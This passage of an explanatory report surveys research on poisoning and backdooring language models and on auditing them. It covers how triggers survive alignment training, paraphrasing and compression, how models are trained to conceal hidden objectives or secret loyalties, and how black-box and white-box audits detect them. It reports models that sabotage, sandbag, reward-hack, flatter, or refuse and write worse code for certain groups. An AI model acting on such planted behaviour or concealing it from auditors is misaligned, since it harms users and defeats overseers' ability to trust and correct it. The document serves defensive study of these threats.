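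A 2023 experiment by Cao and colleagues fits this explanation. They first trained models to comply with harmful requests without any trigger, which raised compliance to between 80 and 100 percent on two test lists. Retraining GPT-3.5 Turbo on 20 refusals, or the Llama-2 models on 20 refusals and 400 ordinary conversations, cut compliance to between 0 and 6 percent. In this case, the fault had appeared on the same kind of request that the new examples covered. The study also reports that a backdoor can survive such retraining.

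Enough unrelated training can also erase a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning and followed them with 100,000 harmless ones, attack success fell to nearly zero. Whether a backdoor survives therefore depends partly on where the poisoned examples fall in the training sequence, which an attacker who contributes to a shared dataset usually can't choose. Without the trigger, the developer can't measure whether attack success has fallen to zero or only to 30 percent.

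### Backdoors planted before alignment training

An attacker can also poison the pretraining data without touching the alignment data. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether such a backdoor would survive a full, clean alignment process. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 percent were poisoned. They then used SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning on clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands in a terminal. The trigger was meant to make the agent download and run a script chosen by the attacker.

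The more successful trigger was a kind of file path that could occur naturally on the computers of a particular company. The researchers gave the agent 32 tries at each request and counted the attack as successful if the agent issued the attacker's command at least once. The attack succeeded against the largest model on 92.0 percent of requests after SFT, 91.3 percent after DPO and 92.7 percent after reinforcement learning. The two smaller models ended at 51.9 and 13.1 percent. When the trigger was a rare string planted in text that the agent reads, even the largest model reached only 10.5 percent.

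These percentages count a request as a success if at least one of 32 tries succeeds, so the success rate of a single try could be much lower. If every request had the same chance *p* of success per try, the chance of at least one success in 32 tries would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^32, and a result of 92.7 percent would correspond to a *p* of about 8 percent. If some requests work better than others, the average *p* must be higher, and it could be as high as 92.7 percent. Even 8 percent would be alarming in an agent that encounters the trigger many times a day.

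Clean SFT made this backdoor usable, because the pretrained model had not learned the format of a conversation with an agent and rarely issued the command. Testing it at that stage would have missed most of the danger. DPO and reinforcement learning after SFT changed little. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean alignment training can teach a model to use tools without correcting what it has wrongly learned about when to use them. Their alignment data did not contradict the planted rule, whereas Souly and colleagues' data directly countered the planted behaviour.

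Capability scores did not reveal the backdoor. After pretraining, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5 percent on five benchmarks, compared with 58.3 percent for a clean model. The finished agents began their answers with the right command 67.2 percent of the time with poison and 64.6 percent without. On requests without the trigger, the poisoned agents issued the attacker's command in at most 0.06 percent of samples.

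The table compares what later training did to these backdoors and faults.

| Planted fault | Stage of planting | Later training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance with harmful requests without a trigger, in GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2 | SFT | 20 refusals, plus 400 ordinary conversations for Llama-2 | Compliance fell from 80–100% to 0–6% |
| Vulnerable code or a hostile phrase, in a Claude model | Fine-tuning | Standard safety training | Survived, especially in larger models |
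| Switch to German, in GPT-3.5 Turbo | SFT | At least 100 German questions answered in English | Attack success below 30% |
| Switch to German, in Pythia | Pretraining | 2,000 German questions answered in English | Attack success near zero |
| Running the attacker's script, in a 4-billion-parameter agent | Pretraining | SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning on clean data | At least one success in 32 tries on 92.7% of requests |

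Hu and colleagues found that attack success rose with model size, but they tested only three sizes, up to 4 billion parameters, which is weak evidence about models many times larger. Their main experiments also used a lot of poison, about 100 million tokens (a share of 0.1 percent), compared with roughly 420,000 tokens in the 250 documents used by Souly and colleagues. In the largest model, some attacks still succeeded at a share of 0.0005 percent, or 500,000 tokens.

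### Data that developers choose for its score

Wu and colleagues built one of their score-raising datasets for FalseReject, a test of helpfulness made up of harmless requests that sound dangerous. Most of the examples taught a model to answer such requests, but 2 percent taught it to refuse questions about preventing self-harm or reducing the risks of drug use. On the unmodified test, the two models trained on this data scored 37.3 and 36.4 points higher than models fine-tuned on the same amount of general data. They refused 91.7 and 99.7 percent of new requests on the poisoned subjects.

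In other scenarios, the attacker had also put requests on those subjects into the test, and the developer trained on the test questions or rewritten versions of them. The models then lost points for refusing, but their scores still rose by 17 to 22 points, presumably because the useful examples added more points than the poisoned ones took away. No model was trained on the same dataset without the poison for comparison, and such a model might have scored just as well or better.

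A model trained on poisoned data can also outscore a clean one by accident. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 harmless examples and, separately, on 1,000 examples that included 100 poisoned ones. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the model scored 95 percent before fine-tuning, 50 percent after the harmless data and 75 percent after the poisoned data. A developer choosing between the two fine-tuned models by this score would have picked the one with the backdoor. The test used only 100 questions, but a 25-point gap is too large to be chance. The researchers suggest the gap arose because the poisoned set was more varied, and say that part of the loss after fine-tuning came from answers in the wrong format.

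Wu and colleagues produced a much weaker backdoor when they used preference data. With DPO, benchmark scores rose again, but the attack succeeded at most 30 percent of the time. The models had learned to prefer the poisoned answers but often did not write them for new prompts. Hillel and colleagues also found DPO less effective than another preference method. However, the attack by Shao and colleagues worked well with DPO, so developers can't rely on it as a defence.

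Rewriting the training data removes some triggers but not others. Wu and colleagues had three commercial models paraphrase poisoned MMLU questions, as developers sometimes do to produce new training examples. Rare tokens disappeared completely and invisible characters almost completely, but a trigger based on the topic of a question survived in at least 99.6 percent of cases. Training on the rewritten questions still produced a topic backdoor that worked more than 99 percent of the time. A topic survives paraphrasing because it is part of the question's meaning, but this also makes it more likely than a rare string to appear in an auditor's test questions, so the attacker runs some risk of exposure.

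Wu and colleagues trained each configuration only once and did not test whether real developers would adopt the data. Developers may also consider who supplied a dataset, what it costs and whether their organisation allows it.

### Changes after the test

A test result applies to the version of the model that was tested. Customers often run a different version, either compressed to run on a cheaper computer or fine-tuned on their own data. Either change could strengthen or weaken a planted fault, so a model that passed its tests may behave differently once deployed.

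Hughes and colleagues measured how backdoors respond to pruning, a form of compression that removes parts of the network. Removing half of the attention heads, one of the network's main components, cut the average success of backdoors against refusals from about 21 to 10 percent, while MMLU accuracy fell by about a quarter. For backdoors that produced a negative tone, removing half reduced success from 46 to about 26 percent, but removing 90 percent raised it to between 61 and 81 percent. At 90 percent, the models were only guessing on MMLU and may have been writing badly, so some of the apparent negativity could be an error by the judge.

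Compressed copies also give third parties a chance to tamper with a model. Pallakonda and colleagues point out that other people quickly repackage popular open models in compressed form, and that many users download those copies instead of the original. Whoever makes a copy can retrain the model first, just as the original publisher could, so a clean result for the original doesn't show that the copy is clean.

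A checksum, a short code computed from a file, can confirm that a deployed model is identical to the one an auditor tested. If anyone has compressed or fine-tuned the model since then, the auditor needs to test the new version.

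## What can an auditor find by questioning the model?

Anyone who can send prompts to a model can audit it without seeing its weights or training data. Such a black-box audit can test much more than a benchmark does, because the auditor chooses what to look for and under which conditions. In the published tests, auditors often found planted behaviour that shows up in ordinary conversation, but they seldom found behaviour that depends on a narrow condition unless they already knew roughly where to look.

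### One task in many contexts

A benchmark tests a model on many different questions under one set of conditions, whereas a targeted black-box audit tests for one harmful behaviour under many. The auditor chooses the behaviour and a task in which it could appear, then repeats the task while changing the context, such as the date, the user, the topic, the tools available to the model or the hostile text in its data. If the change is irrelevant to the task, the answers should stay much the same. A context in which the chosen behaviour becomes more common deserves a closer look. BEAT, by contrast, acts only when a user sends a suspicious input.

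Suppose a supermarket wants to know whether its shopping assistant secretly favours Brightpot, an invented brand of stock cube. The auditor asks 200 times for a shopping list for tomato soup, and Brightpot appears on 4 lists, or 2 percent. The auditor then makes the same request 200 times in each of 24 contexts, such as a different date or a user who mentions having children. The rate stays close to 2 percent in 23 of them, but when the user mentions living in Norway, Brightpot appears on 22 lists, or 11 percent. If the context made no difference, fewer than one comparison in 1,000 would show so large a gap, and the chance of seeing one in any of the 24 comparisons would be below 1 percent.

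The auditor now knows that the answers differ for users in Norway, but not why. Perhaps Norwegian shops sell hardly any other brand. The same prompts should therefore go to a clean control or, if there is none, to other companies' models. The quantity of interest is

effect = (suspect's rate in the context − its usual rate) − (control's rate in the context − its usual rate)

If the control also rises, from 2 to 10 percent, the effect is (11 − 2) − (10 − 2) = 1 percentage point, which is no longer grounds for suspicion.

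This kind of test would quickly expose some of the faults described earlier. An auditor who tried different dates and recorded tool calls would probably catch the SilentCall agent on the first request from the year that triggers the fault. For PoisonedAlign, the auditor would vary a second instruction hidden in the data.

Questioning the model is difficult because there are so many possible contexts. With five features and ten possible values for each, an auditor who changes one feature at a time from a default needs 46 contexts, or 9,200 answers at 200 per context. Testing every combination requires 100,000 contexts and 20 million answers. The smaller test would miss a backdoor that is triggered only when a certain date and a certain topic appear together.

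### Blind audits and confessions

In a blind audit, the auditors look for a planted fault without knowing what it is. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran one in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue and conceal an objective of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in a scoring system instead of doing the task well. Four teams with different levels of access then investigated the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found the objective.

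That result is weak evidence about questioning alone, because some of the successful methods did more than question the model. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that methods that inspect a model's internal activity could recover the objective, but direct questions about it never succeeded under realistic conditions. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on capability tests.

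AuditBench uses 56 models instead of one, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in many answers, while others need a particular context, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers started from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and taught each behaviour in two ways, with conversations that show it and with invented documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to reveal the behaviour, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

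According to Anthropic, where several of the researchers work, the models taught from documents admitted their behaviour on more than half of the test prompts before this concealment training. After the stronger method, both kinds of model admitted it on less than 2 percent. The test was demanding because it included prefills, in which the tester writes the opening words of the model's answer.

Poisoned alignment data normally consist of examples of a behaviour rather than descriptions of it, so the models taught from conversations are the closer comparison. Most of these models did not confess reliably even before the concealment training. An attacker may therefore need no extra steps to keep a poisoned model from confessing.

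### An automated investigator

Sheshadri and colleagues used an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, to test what an auditor could find without a confession. The agent questioned each target until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each target with each set of tools.

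With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. It reliably identified behaviours that appear in everyday answers, such as flattery and self-promotion. The best additional tools had another model write up to 100 varied prompts at a time and returned all the target's answers to the agent. One version gave the target raw text to continue, without the usual chat format, and raised success to 58.0 percent. The technique gave no improvement when the agent had to write the prompts itself, partly because the agent never tried it in two thirds of those runs.

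Most of the gain came from the models taught from documents. For models taught from conversations and given the stronger concealment training, the tools' average success rate was only 22.2 percent, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. Such concealment training is realistic mainly for a publisher who controls the whole process.

Different ways of questioning also found different faults. In some runs, the agent could read summaries of conversations produced by Petri, an automated auditing program, using its standard scenarios. In 41 of 64 runs with these summaries, the agent found a tendency to agree with users who are wrong, compared with 17 when it only chatted. But it found an excessive concern for animal welfare in 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 when it only chatted. With the summaries, it spent less effort on its own questions and more on following up Petri's leads,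 and its overall success fell to 30.9 percent.

Sometimes the agent had the evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One planted behaviour makes a model steadily more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this, but the agent mistook it for flattery. Checking a specific suspicion is easier than coming up with the right one, which is a good reason to name the suspected behaviour before an audit begins.

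The hit rates are generous in one respect, since the agent can make nine wrong guesses without penalty. There is also no false-positive rate, because every model in the collection has a planted behaviour. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) did include benign models. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that Anthropic's researchers had trained to sabotage the company, and flagged neither of the two benign ones. The saboteurs had not been trained in concealment, which made them easier to catch. Two benign models are also far too few to measure false alarms, since a method that wrongly flagged 78 percent of benign models would still clear both about one time in twenty.

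### Letting the model write the user's messages

An auditor can also have a chat model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. These messages may resemble the model's training conversations and so hint at the condition that triggers a planted behaviour.

One behaviour in AuditBench is to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treat everyone else normally. The agent rarely found this in ordinary chat because it had no reason to say it worked there. When the agent had the target write user messages, some of the invented users said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated staff of different companies, and found the bias in 15 of 16 runs on one target and 14 of 16 on another, both with the weaker concealment training.

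Hasan and Hossain tried a simpler procedure in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (August 2026). They sent the model an ordinary opening message, such as a request for a joke or a coffee recipe, then sent each answer back to it as the next message, for up to ten steps. They tested six backdoored models with 3 to 15 billion parameters, using 20 opening messages for each. An auditor using this method doesn't need to know the trigger and sends at most 200 queries per model.

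In five of the six models, at least one chain set off a backdoor. Chains succeeded for 23 of the 120 combinations of model and opening message (19.2 percent). Sending the same opening message ten times worked for only one combination, in which the message was a request for help with lost login details, a subject already close to the planted behaviour.

The study reports a precision of 92 percent, because 23 of the 25 alarms came from backdoored models. Someone deciding whether to use a downloaded model needs to know how many models were flagged, which was five of the six backdoored models and one of the six clean ones. Both false alarms came from the clean version of Llama-3.2, while the backdoored version set off only one alarm. The false alarms occurred because the program that checked the answers searched for telltale words, and the clean model had mentioned surveillance in an innocent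 discussion. Stopping after four steps would have kept all five detections and avoided both false alarms, but the researchers chose that cutoff using the same results, so it needs a new test.

A more serious limitation is that 80 percent of the 2,000 fine-tuning examples were poisoned. Hasan and Hossain think this explains much of the method's success. When a model writes the user's message, it tends to produce text like the user messages in its training data, and four fifths of those were triggers. The method produced a hit about once in 46 queries. If the hit rate fell in proportion to the poison rate, an auditor would need about 3,700 queries per hit for a model with 1 percent poisoned data. The true relation could be quite different, and nobody has tested it yet.

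The planted outputs were also easy to recognise, because each one printed the name of an attack. If a chain had led instead to a program with a subtle security flaw, the word search would have missed it. The comparison models were the originals from before fine-tuning, so the study can't show how often the method would flag a model fine-tuned on clean data.

### A loyalty to one politician

Lamerton and Roger studied a fault that appears under much narrower conditions. Their three models, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, encouraged extreme and harmful actions if the user already held extreme views and acting on them would help one particular politician. Each model did this in about 70 percent of test conversations that met both conditions. The rate was at most 2.5 percent when the conversation was about that politician but the user did not hold extreme views, and at most 1 percent when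 it was about a different politician.

The researchers audited the three models at five levels of prior knowledge. One set of audits used fixed prompts for five techniques, ranging from direct questions to having the model write both sides of a conversation. Each technique had ten prompts, and the researchers sampled three answers per prompt. In a second set, Petri held 20 conversations with each model at each knowledge level. The table shows the results.

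| What the auditor knew | Loyalty found with fixed prompts | Result of Petri's conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | No reliable difference from untrained models |
| Models can also have secret loyalties | 0% | No reliable difference |
| The same, and the kind of user who brings out the behaviour | 0% | No reliable difference |
| That loyalties exist, and the politician's name | 0–17%, depending on model and technique | No reliable difference |
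| Both the kind of user and the politician | 18% for the 7B model | Planted behaviour in 40–50% of conversations |

Knowing the politician's name raised detection with fixed prompts from zero to about 5 percent across the techniques and the three models. Direct questions detected the loyalty most often, at 10 to 17 percent. The fixed prompts never produced a false alarm on untrained models. For three further 7B models, the researchers diluted the poisoned data to between 3 and 12.5 percent of the training mixture. The loyalty still appeared in 56 to 65 percent of suitable conversations with these models, but no technique found it in more than 3 percent of answers when the auditor knew only the name.

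These prompts failed, but other questions might work. Even a technique that never succeeded in 30 answers from a model could have a true success rate of up to about 10 percent. An answer to the fixed prompts counted as a success only if it named the politician and identified the right kind of user and the right behaviour, so vague admissions did not count. This strictness was necessary because models under pressure often invent secret objectives. A judge model that had been warned about this flagged 106 answers, but a human check confirmed only 71.

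Even fully informed auditors could have misread the results. Petri drew the planted behaviour from the smallest model in 40 percent of conversations, but the version not trained to show it gave similar answers in 70 percent, because the small model was easily prompted to give harmful advice. Without this comparison, an auditor might have mistaken a model with no planted behaviour for a disloyal one.

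A better test of loyalty is to keep the extreme user and change only the politician. Lamerton and Roger did this with the 7B model and four other politicians. With the fixed prompts, the behaviour appeared in 18 percent of answers for the right politician and 4 to 8 percent for the others. Petri's scores separated the right politician from the others on three of four measures. So varying the context can confirm a loyalty, but only if the auditor's candidates include the right politician and the right kind of user.

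This search would take 200,000 conversations if an auditor tested 50 possible kinds of user with each of 200 politicians and held 20 conversations for each pair. Once the auditor has the right pair, and conversations close enough to those in the training data, the auditor needs very few. At an activation rate of 70 percent, three conversations would have a 97 percent chance of showing the behaviour at least once.

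These models may be harder to catch than a real case in some ways and easier in others. Their loyalty appeared less reliably in Petri's conversations than in the researchers' own test set, so the auditors missed some of it because it never appeared in the conversations they held. An attacker with better data might produce a loyalty that works in more situations, which would be more dangerous but would also give an auditor more chances to see it. Screening the training data was much more effective than questioning these models.

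### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive words

The experiments so far used models that researchers had altered. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike, describes a context-variation test of DeepSeek-R1, a model that people were already using. The Chinese company DeepSeek released this 671-billion-parameter model in January 2025. CrowdStrike ran the published weights itself, so filters in DeepSeek's app could not affect the answers.

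One study used 50 programming tasks and varied only the description of the customer, for example to a financial institution or an organisation based in Taiwan. With 121 descriptions and five answers to each prompt, this produced 30,250 answers. A judge model then rated the security of the code.

DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19 percent of cases with no such description, and in 27.2 percent when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50 percent, but the relative increase is 43 percent, or 8.2 percentage points. The customer's location had no bearing on the tasks, so it should not have affected the quality of the code.

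The Tibet figure alone is not conclusive. It rests on 250 answers, and if the baseline does too, the gap is about 2.2 standard errors. Among 120 comparisons, chance would produce about three gaps of that size. The wider pattern is more convincing. CrowdStrike found significantly less secure code when the prompt mentioned Falun Gong, the Uyghurs or Tibet, all subjects the Chinese government is known to be sensitive about. A smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers showed the same pattern, often more strongly, but because of that training it is hardly independent evidence.

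In 91 percent of 85 cases, the judge model agreed with a human about whether code was vulnerable. Its mistakes could explain the pattern only if they were more common for code written for the sensitive customers. Refusals can be counted without judging whether code is secure. DeepSeek-R1 refused 45 percent of requests for code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always complied. Before some of these refusals, it wrote a detailed plan for the program.

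CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine the cause, but considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and CrowdStrike suspects that training the model to do so had a side effect. The model may have learned to associate certain groups with something bad, which may have made its work for them worse. This would be emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow subject changes a model's behaviour much more widely.

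The tests don't exclude deliberate sabotage. It is also possible that the pretraining text mentioning these groups happened to contain worse code. All three explanations could lead to the same answers, so asking more questions of the same kind will not distinguish between them. Running the tests on the model from before alignment training would at least show whether the pattern arose before or during that training. To test the suspected side effect, someone would have to repeat the alignment training without the political examples.

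The pattern therefore doesn't prove poisoning. But a software company has reason to avoid a coding assistant that writes worse code for some of the company's customers, whatever the cause. CrowdStrike advises companies to test a model in the setting where they will use it rather than rely on general benchmarks.

### Confirmed cases

A search up to 7 October 2026 found no publicly confirmed case of malicious poisoning in the alignment data of a released model, excluding models that researchers poisoned and published for study. Strange answers alone would not confirm a case, so investigators would have to find the poisoned examples or obtain a credible account from someone involved. Ideally, they would also show that a model trained without those examples lacks the fault.

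The lack of a confirmed case of a planted weakness is only weak evidence that nobody has tried to plant one. Blind audits missed many planted behaviours even though the auditors knew something was there. Users of a released model have no such warning, and outsiders can rarely inspect its training data. A developer who discovered poisoned examples before release could also delete them, retrain the model and never mention it.

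## What does access to the weights add?

An auditor who holds a model's weights can run it as often as their computers allow, control how it chooses each token, and measure the activity inside the network. These white-box methods have exposed many planted backdoors, but most need something an auditor may not have, such as a list of candidate triggers that includes the real one, a correct guess about the planted behaviour, or a comparable model without the backdoor.

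### Trying candidate triggers

The most direct way to find a trigger is to insert candidate triggers one at a time into a set of test prompts and see which ones change the model's behaviour. Hughes and colleagues did this with the ToxScreen models, assuming that the auditor knows which behaviour to look for, such as complying with harmful requests. They took about 24,000 random tokens from a model's vocabulary, inserted each into about 150 prompts, and ranked the tokens by attack success rate. This requires about 3.6 million answers per model. The method uses only the model's outputs, but it is practical mainly for someone who can run the model themselves.

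The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. In a random ranking, it would come first about once in 24,000 cases. However, the researchers had added the planted trigger to the list, and they inserted every candidate in the position the trigger had occupied during training. The test therefore shows that an auditor can often recognise a trigger that is already on the list.

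Whether a real auditor's list of candidate triggers would include the right one depends mainly on the trigger's length. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so an auditor could try them all one at a time. But there are more than 16 billion ordered pairs of tokens, and many triggers are longer than two tokens.

The auditor may not need the exact trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that other words also caused the harmful behaviour in backdoored models, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. The ToxScreen scoring would treat such a word as a false positive, since only the planted trigger counts as a hit.

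Hughes and colleagues also tried to construct the trigger with a gradient-based search. The search starts with a short string and calculates which replacement tokens would most increase the chance of a chosen response, such as one that begins by agreeing to help. It tests the most promising replacements, keeps the best, and repeats. It never recovered a planted trigger, but produced strings that jailbroke the model, because any string that brings out the chosen response meets its criterion, even if the string is unrelated to the backdoor.

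### Telling a trigger from a jailbreak

The token ranking has a similar problem in models that react to almost any odd addition to a prompt. In the 8-billion-parameter model where the median random token had a success rate of 53 percent, the planted trigger reached 97 percent. With 150 prompts, the standard error at 53 percent is about 4 points. If every random token had a true rate of 53 percent, the best of 24,000 would reach about 70 percent by chance, so the trigger would still stand out.

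In other models it did not. The trigger also ranked first in the 4-billion-parameter safety classifier, but that rank meant little because nearly all the random tokens also changed the verdict. In a model of the same size with a backdoor against refusals, the trigger ranked only 345th.

To separate triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues measured what each token does to the model's refusal mechanism. Earlier research had linked refusal to a particular direction in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Let *h*(θ, *x*) be the activations for weights θ and input *x*, and let *d* be the refusal direction. The strength of refusal is then

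*B* = *h*(θ, *x*) · *d*

The researchers next take a mixed second derivative, which is why they call this a curvature measure:

*M* = ∂²*B*/∂θ∂*x*

*M* describes how small changes to the input alter the influence of the weights on refusal. Its largest singular value, σ, is the strongest such effect that any change of a given size can have. For each candidate token, they calculate

ρ = σ with the token / σ without it

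When a model refuses a request normally, σ is large. The hypothesis is that a trigger bypasses the refusal mechanism, so σ falls sharply, whereas a jailbreak token overcomes refusal with a smaller fall. For example, if σ is 10 without any token, 9 with one token and 3 with another, the ratios to the value without a token are 0.9 and 0.3, and only the second token looks like a trigger.

The researchers kept only the candidates with an attack success rate of at least 30 percent and a ratio of at most 0.80. This filter removed most of the jailbreak-like tokens and kept nearly all the planted triggers. In the backdoor tied to one president, the names of two other presidents gave ratios between 0.14 and 0.22.

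These results are promising but preliminary. The study's description of the method sets the threshold at 0.70, not 0.80. If the researchers changed it after seeing the results, the method will look better than it is. They also averaged the results for the planted triggers into one point per model size and reported no false-positive rate for the combined test. To use the measure for another behaviour, an auditor must first find the direction that corresponds to it.

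The TrojAI programme encountered a related difficulty. Its final report describes detecting trojans by weight analysis and trigger reconstruction, but also discusses "natural" trojans, which are inputs that act like triggers in models nobody has poisoned. After several years of work, the programme still listed unsolved problems in detection.

### Making the model repeat its poisoned data

Microsoft's scanner, described in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), gets its candidate triggers from the model itself. It relies on the fact that language models memorise parts of their training data. The backdoored models in the study reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean examples. The auditor needs the model files, but no training data, clean control or knowledge of the trigger.

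The scanner gives the model only the formatting markers that normally come just before a user's message and lets it continue. The model often writes something close to a training example. The scanner repeats this with 510 sampling settings, then searches the outputs for recurring strings using a technique from DNA analysis. A trigger should be among these strings because it occurs in many poisoned examples.

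The next step is to cut the recurring strings into short sequences of tokens, place each sequence before a few ordinary prompts, and score it by three signals. One is based on attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens attended to one another, while the other tokens in the prompt attended little to them.

Another signal is a fall in the entropy of the output:

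*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Here *p* is the probability of each possible next token. The entropy is 3 bits if eight tokens are equally likely and zero if one token is certain. A trigger that always produces the same phrase therefore brings the entropy close to zero. The last signal is that the model's usual answer becomes much less likely when the trigger is present.

The scanner keeps the ten best candidates and compares the model's answers with and without each one. It flags the model if a candidate makes the answers to different prompts much more alike or at least doubles the share of programs with security flaws.

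The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed-output backdoor and 5 of 6 trained to write insecure code when triggered. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so few, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 21 percent at 95 percent confidence. When the scanner missed a fixed-output backdoor, the trigger either had not emerged as a recurring string or had not made the final ten. The scanner detected more backdoors than BAIT in each of the three model families where BAIT finished within 24 hours.

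Bullwinkel and colleagues say their method assumes no knowledge of the planted behaviour, but this is true only of the search for candidates. The final step can recognise only fixed outputs and insecure code. The researchers acknowledge that an auditor would have to add another scoring rule to find a hidden tool call.

Hughes and colleagues object that the scanner assumes a single fixed phrase at the start of every prompt and would not extend to triggers that are scattered or change position. Bullwinkel and colleagues agree that they focused on fixed triggers. In its announcement, Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and recommends using it alongside other defences.

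The scanner also fails if the model has not memorised the poisoned examples. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found only weak evidence of memorised examples in a backdoored model they had trained. Their model reacted to an attitude that users could express in many ways, so there may have been no single phrase to memorise.

### Comparing weights with a clean control

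Fine-tuning always changes a model's weights. An auditor with a clean control can ask whether the suspect's weights moved further from the original model than the control's did. Pallakonda and colleagues tested this on their SilentCall agents. For each block of weights they examined, they calculated the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

*D* = max |*F*(*w*) − *F*₀(*w*)|

*F*(*w*) is the share of weights in the fine-tuned model that are no larger than *w*, and *F*₀(*w*) is the same share in the original model. *D* is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. The researchers used the largest *D* in each model as its overall drift.

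| Model size | Drift of clean control | Drift of poisoned SFT model | Ratio | Ratio after the same number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 0.0030 | 0.0067 | 2.20 | 1.95 |
| 8 billion parameters | 0.0280 | 0.0410 | 1.46 | 1.25 |

At both sizes, the poisoned model drifted further than the clean control. But the larger clean control drifted about four times as far as the smaller poisoned model, so a drift value means little without a control built from the same original model.

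The last column shows each poisoned model halfway through its run to correct for its longer training, but the comparison is still not quite equal. The learning rate falls during each run, and the control had finished its run while the poisoned model was only halfway through. If the schedule spanned each full run, the poisoned model's learning rates added up to about 60 percent more than the control's. The control's drift grew by only about 5 percent over the second half of its training, so the difference in learning rates probably does not explain the ratio of 1.95, though it could explain part of the 1.25.

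Pallakonda and colleagues suggest flagging models with a drift ratio above 1.3, but the larger poisoned model falls below that threshold at equal steps. The threshold is provisional because they used only one control per model size. They also compared activations on 500 ordinary prompts, which gave a ratio of 1.20 for the larger model but only 1.04 for the smaller one.

Training a control took about half an hour on four graphics processors. It is harder to find out the suspect model's training recipe and get the same data without the poison. A publisher could describe the recipe incorrectly, and the researchers did not test how closely the control's recipe has to match. Poisoned examples made up half of the training data in this experiment, so a smaller share might be harder to detect.

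### Sampling at high temperature

Pallakonda and colleagues also tested a method that does not require the suspect model's training recipe. The auditor gives the agent ordinary requests and raises the temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely. If one token is *r* times as likely as another at a temperature of 1, it is *r*^(1/*T*) times as likely at temperature *T*. At a temperature of 2, an advantage of 10,000 to 1 shrinks to 100 to 1. A command that the agent almost never issues without the trigger is therefore more likely to appear.

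At this temperature, the six poisoned agents issued the hidden command in 2.1 to 4.1 percent of ordinary requests. The clean controls never issued it in 12,000 samples. The agent that had not issued the command in the earlier 1,000 ordinary requests now issued it about 2 percent of the time. At that rate, 150 requests give a 95 percent chance of seeing the command at least once.

The researchers identified the hidden command by looking for text they had planted themselves. The controls had never seen this text and, as expected, never produced it. An auditor who doesn't know the command would need a general way to recognise dangerous calls. Pallakonda and colleagues built a detector for monitoring agents in use. At its recommended setting, it wrongly flagged 1.73 percent of legitimate commands, almost as often as the least frequent backdoor appeared.

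In a test of 3,000 requests, this would produce about 50 false alarms, few enough for a person to read. The number could be higher at high temperature, because the agents also make more mistakes. One of the larger poisoned agents issued the command the user wanted 89.7 percent of the time under normal conditions and 69.4 percent at a temperature of 2. The researchers have not tested high-temperature sampling together with a general detector on other hidden commands.

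### Building a substitute for the clean control

Haselhorst and colleagues propose a method for auditors who have no clean control and do not know what behaviour to look for. The auditor takes a public model believed to be clean and fine-tunes it until its activations match the suspect model's on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts rarely contain the trigger, so the fine-tuned model learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour.

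The auditor then gives both models a wider range of prompts and measures how far their activations differ. One version of the score for a prompt *x* is

*s*(*x*) = Σ (1 − cos(*h*copy, *h*suspect))

The sum has one term for each layer of the network, and each term is zero when the two models' activations point in the same direction. The suspect model may be doing something unusual on prompts with high scores.

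The researchers tested eight backdoored models, four of which came from other research teams. In all eight, prompts that contained the trigger scored at least 7 standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts. An auditor would not have those prompts, but prompts on related subjects may also score highly. One backdoor responded to users who expressed an obsession with a certain series of novels. When the researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts, the group about that series came first, although its prompts did not meet the full trigger condition.

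A language model wrote these groups without being told about any backdoor, but the researchers asked it to include a few subjects close to the triggers. This made the search easier, as including the planted trigger did in ToxScreen. A trigger that is a random string has no related subjects, so this method is unlikely to lead an auditor to it. The signal was also weak for political censorship in a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, where none of the ten highest-ranked groups was relevant.

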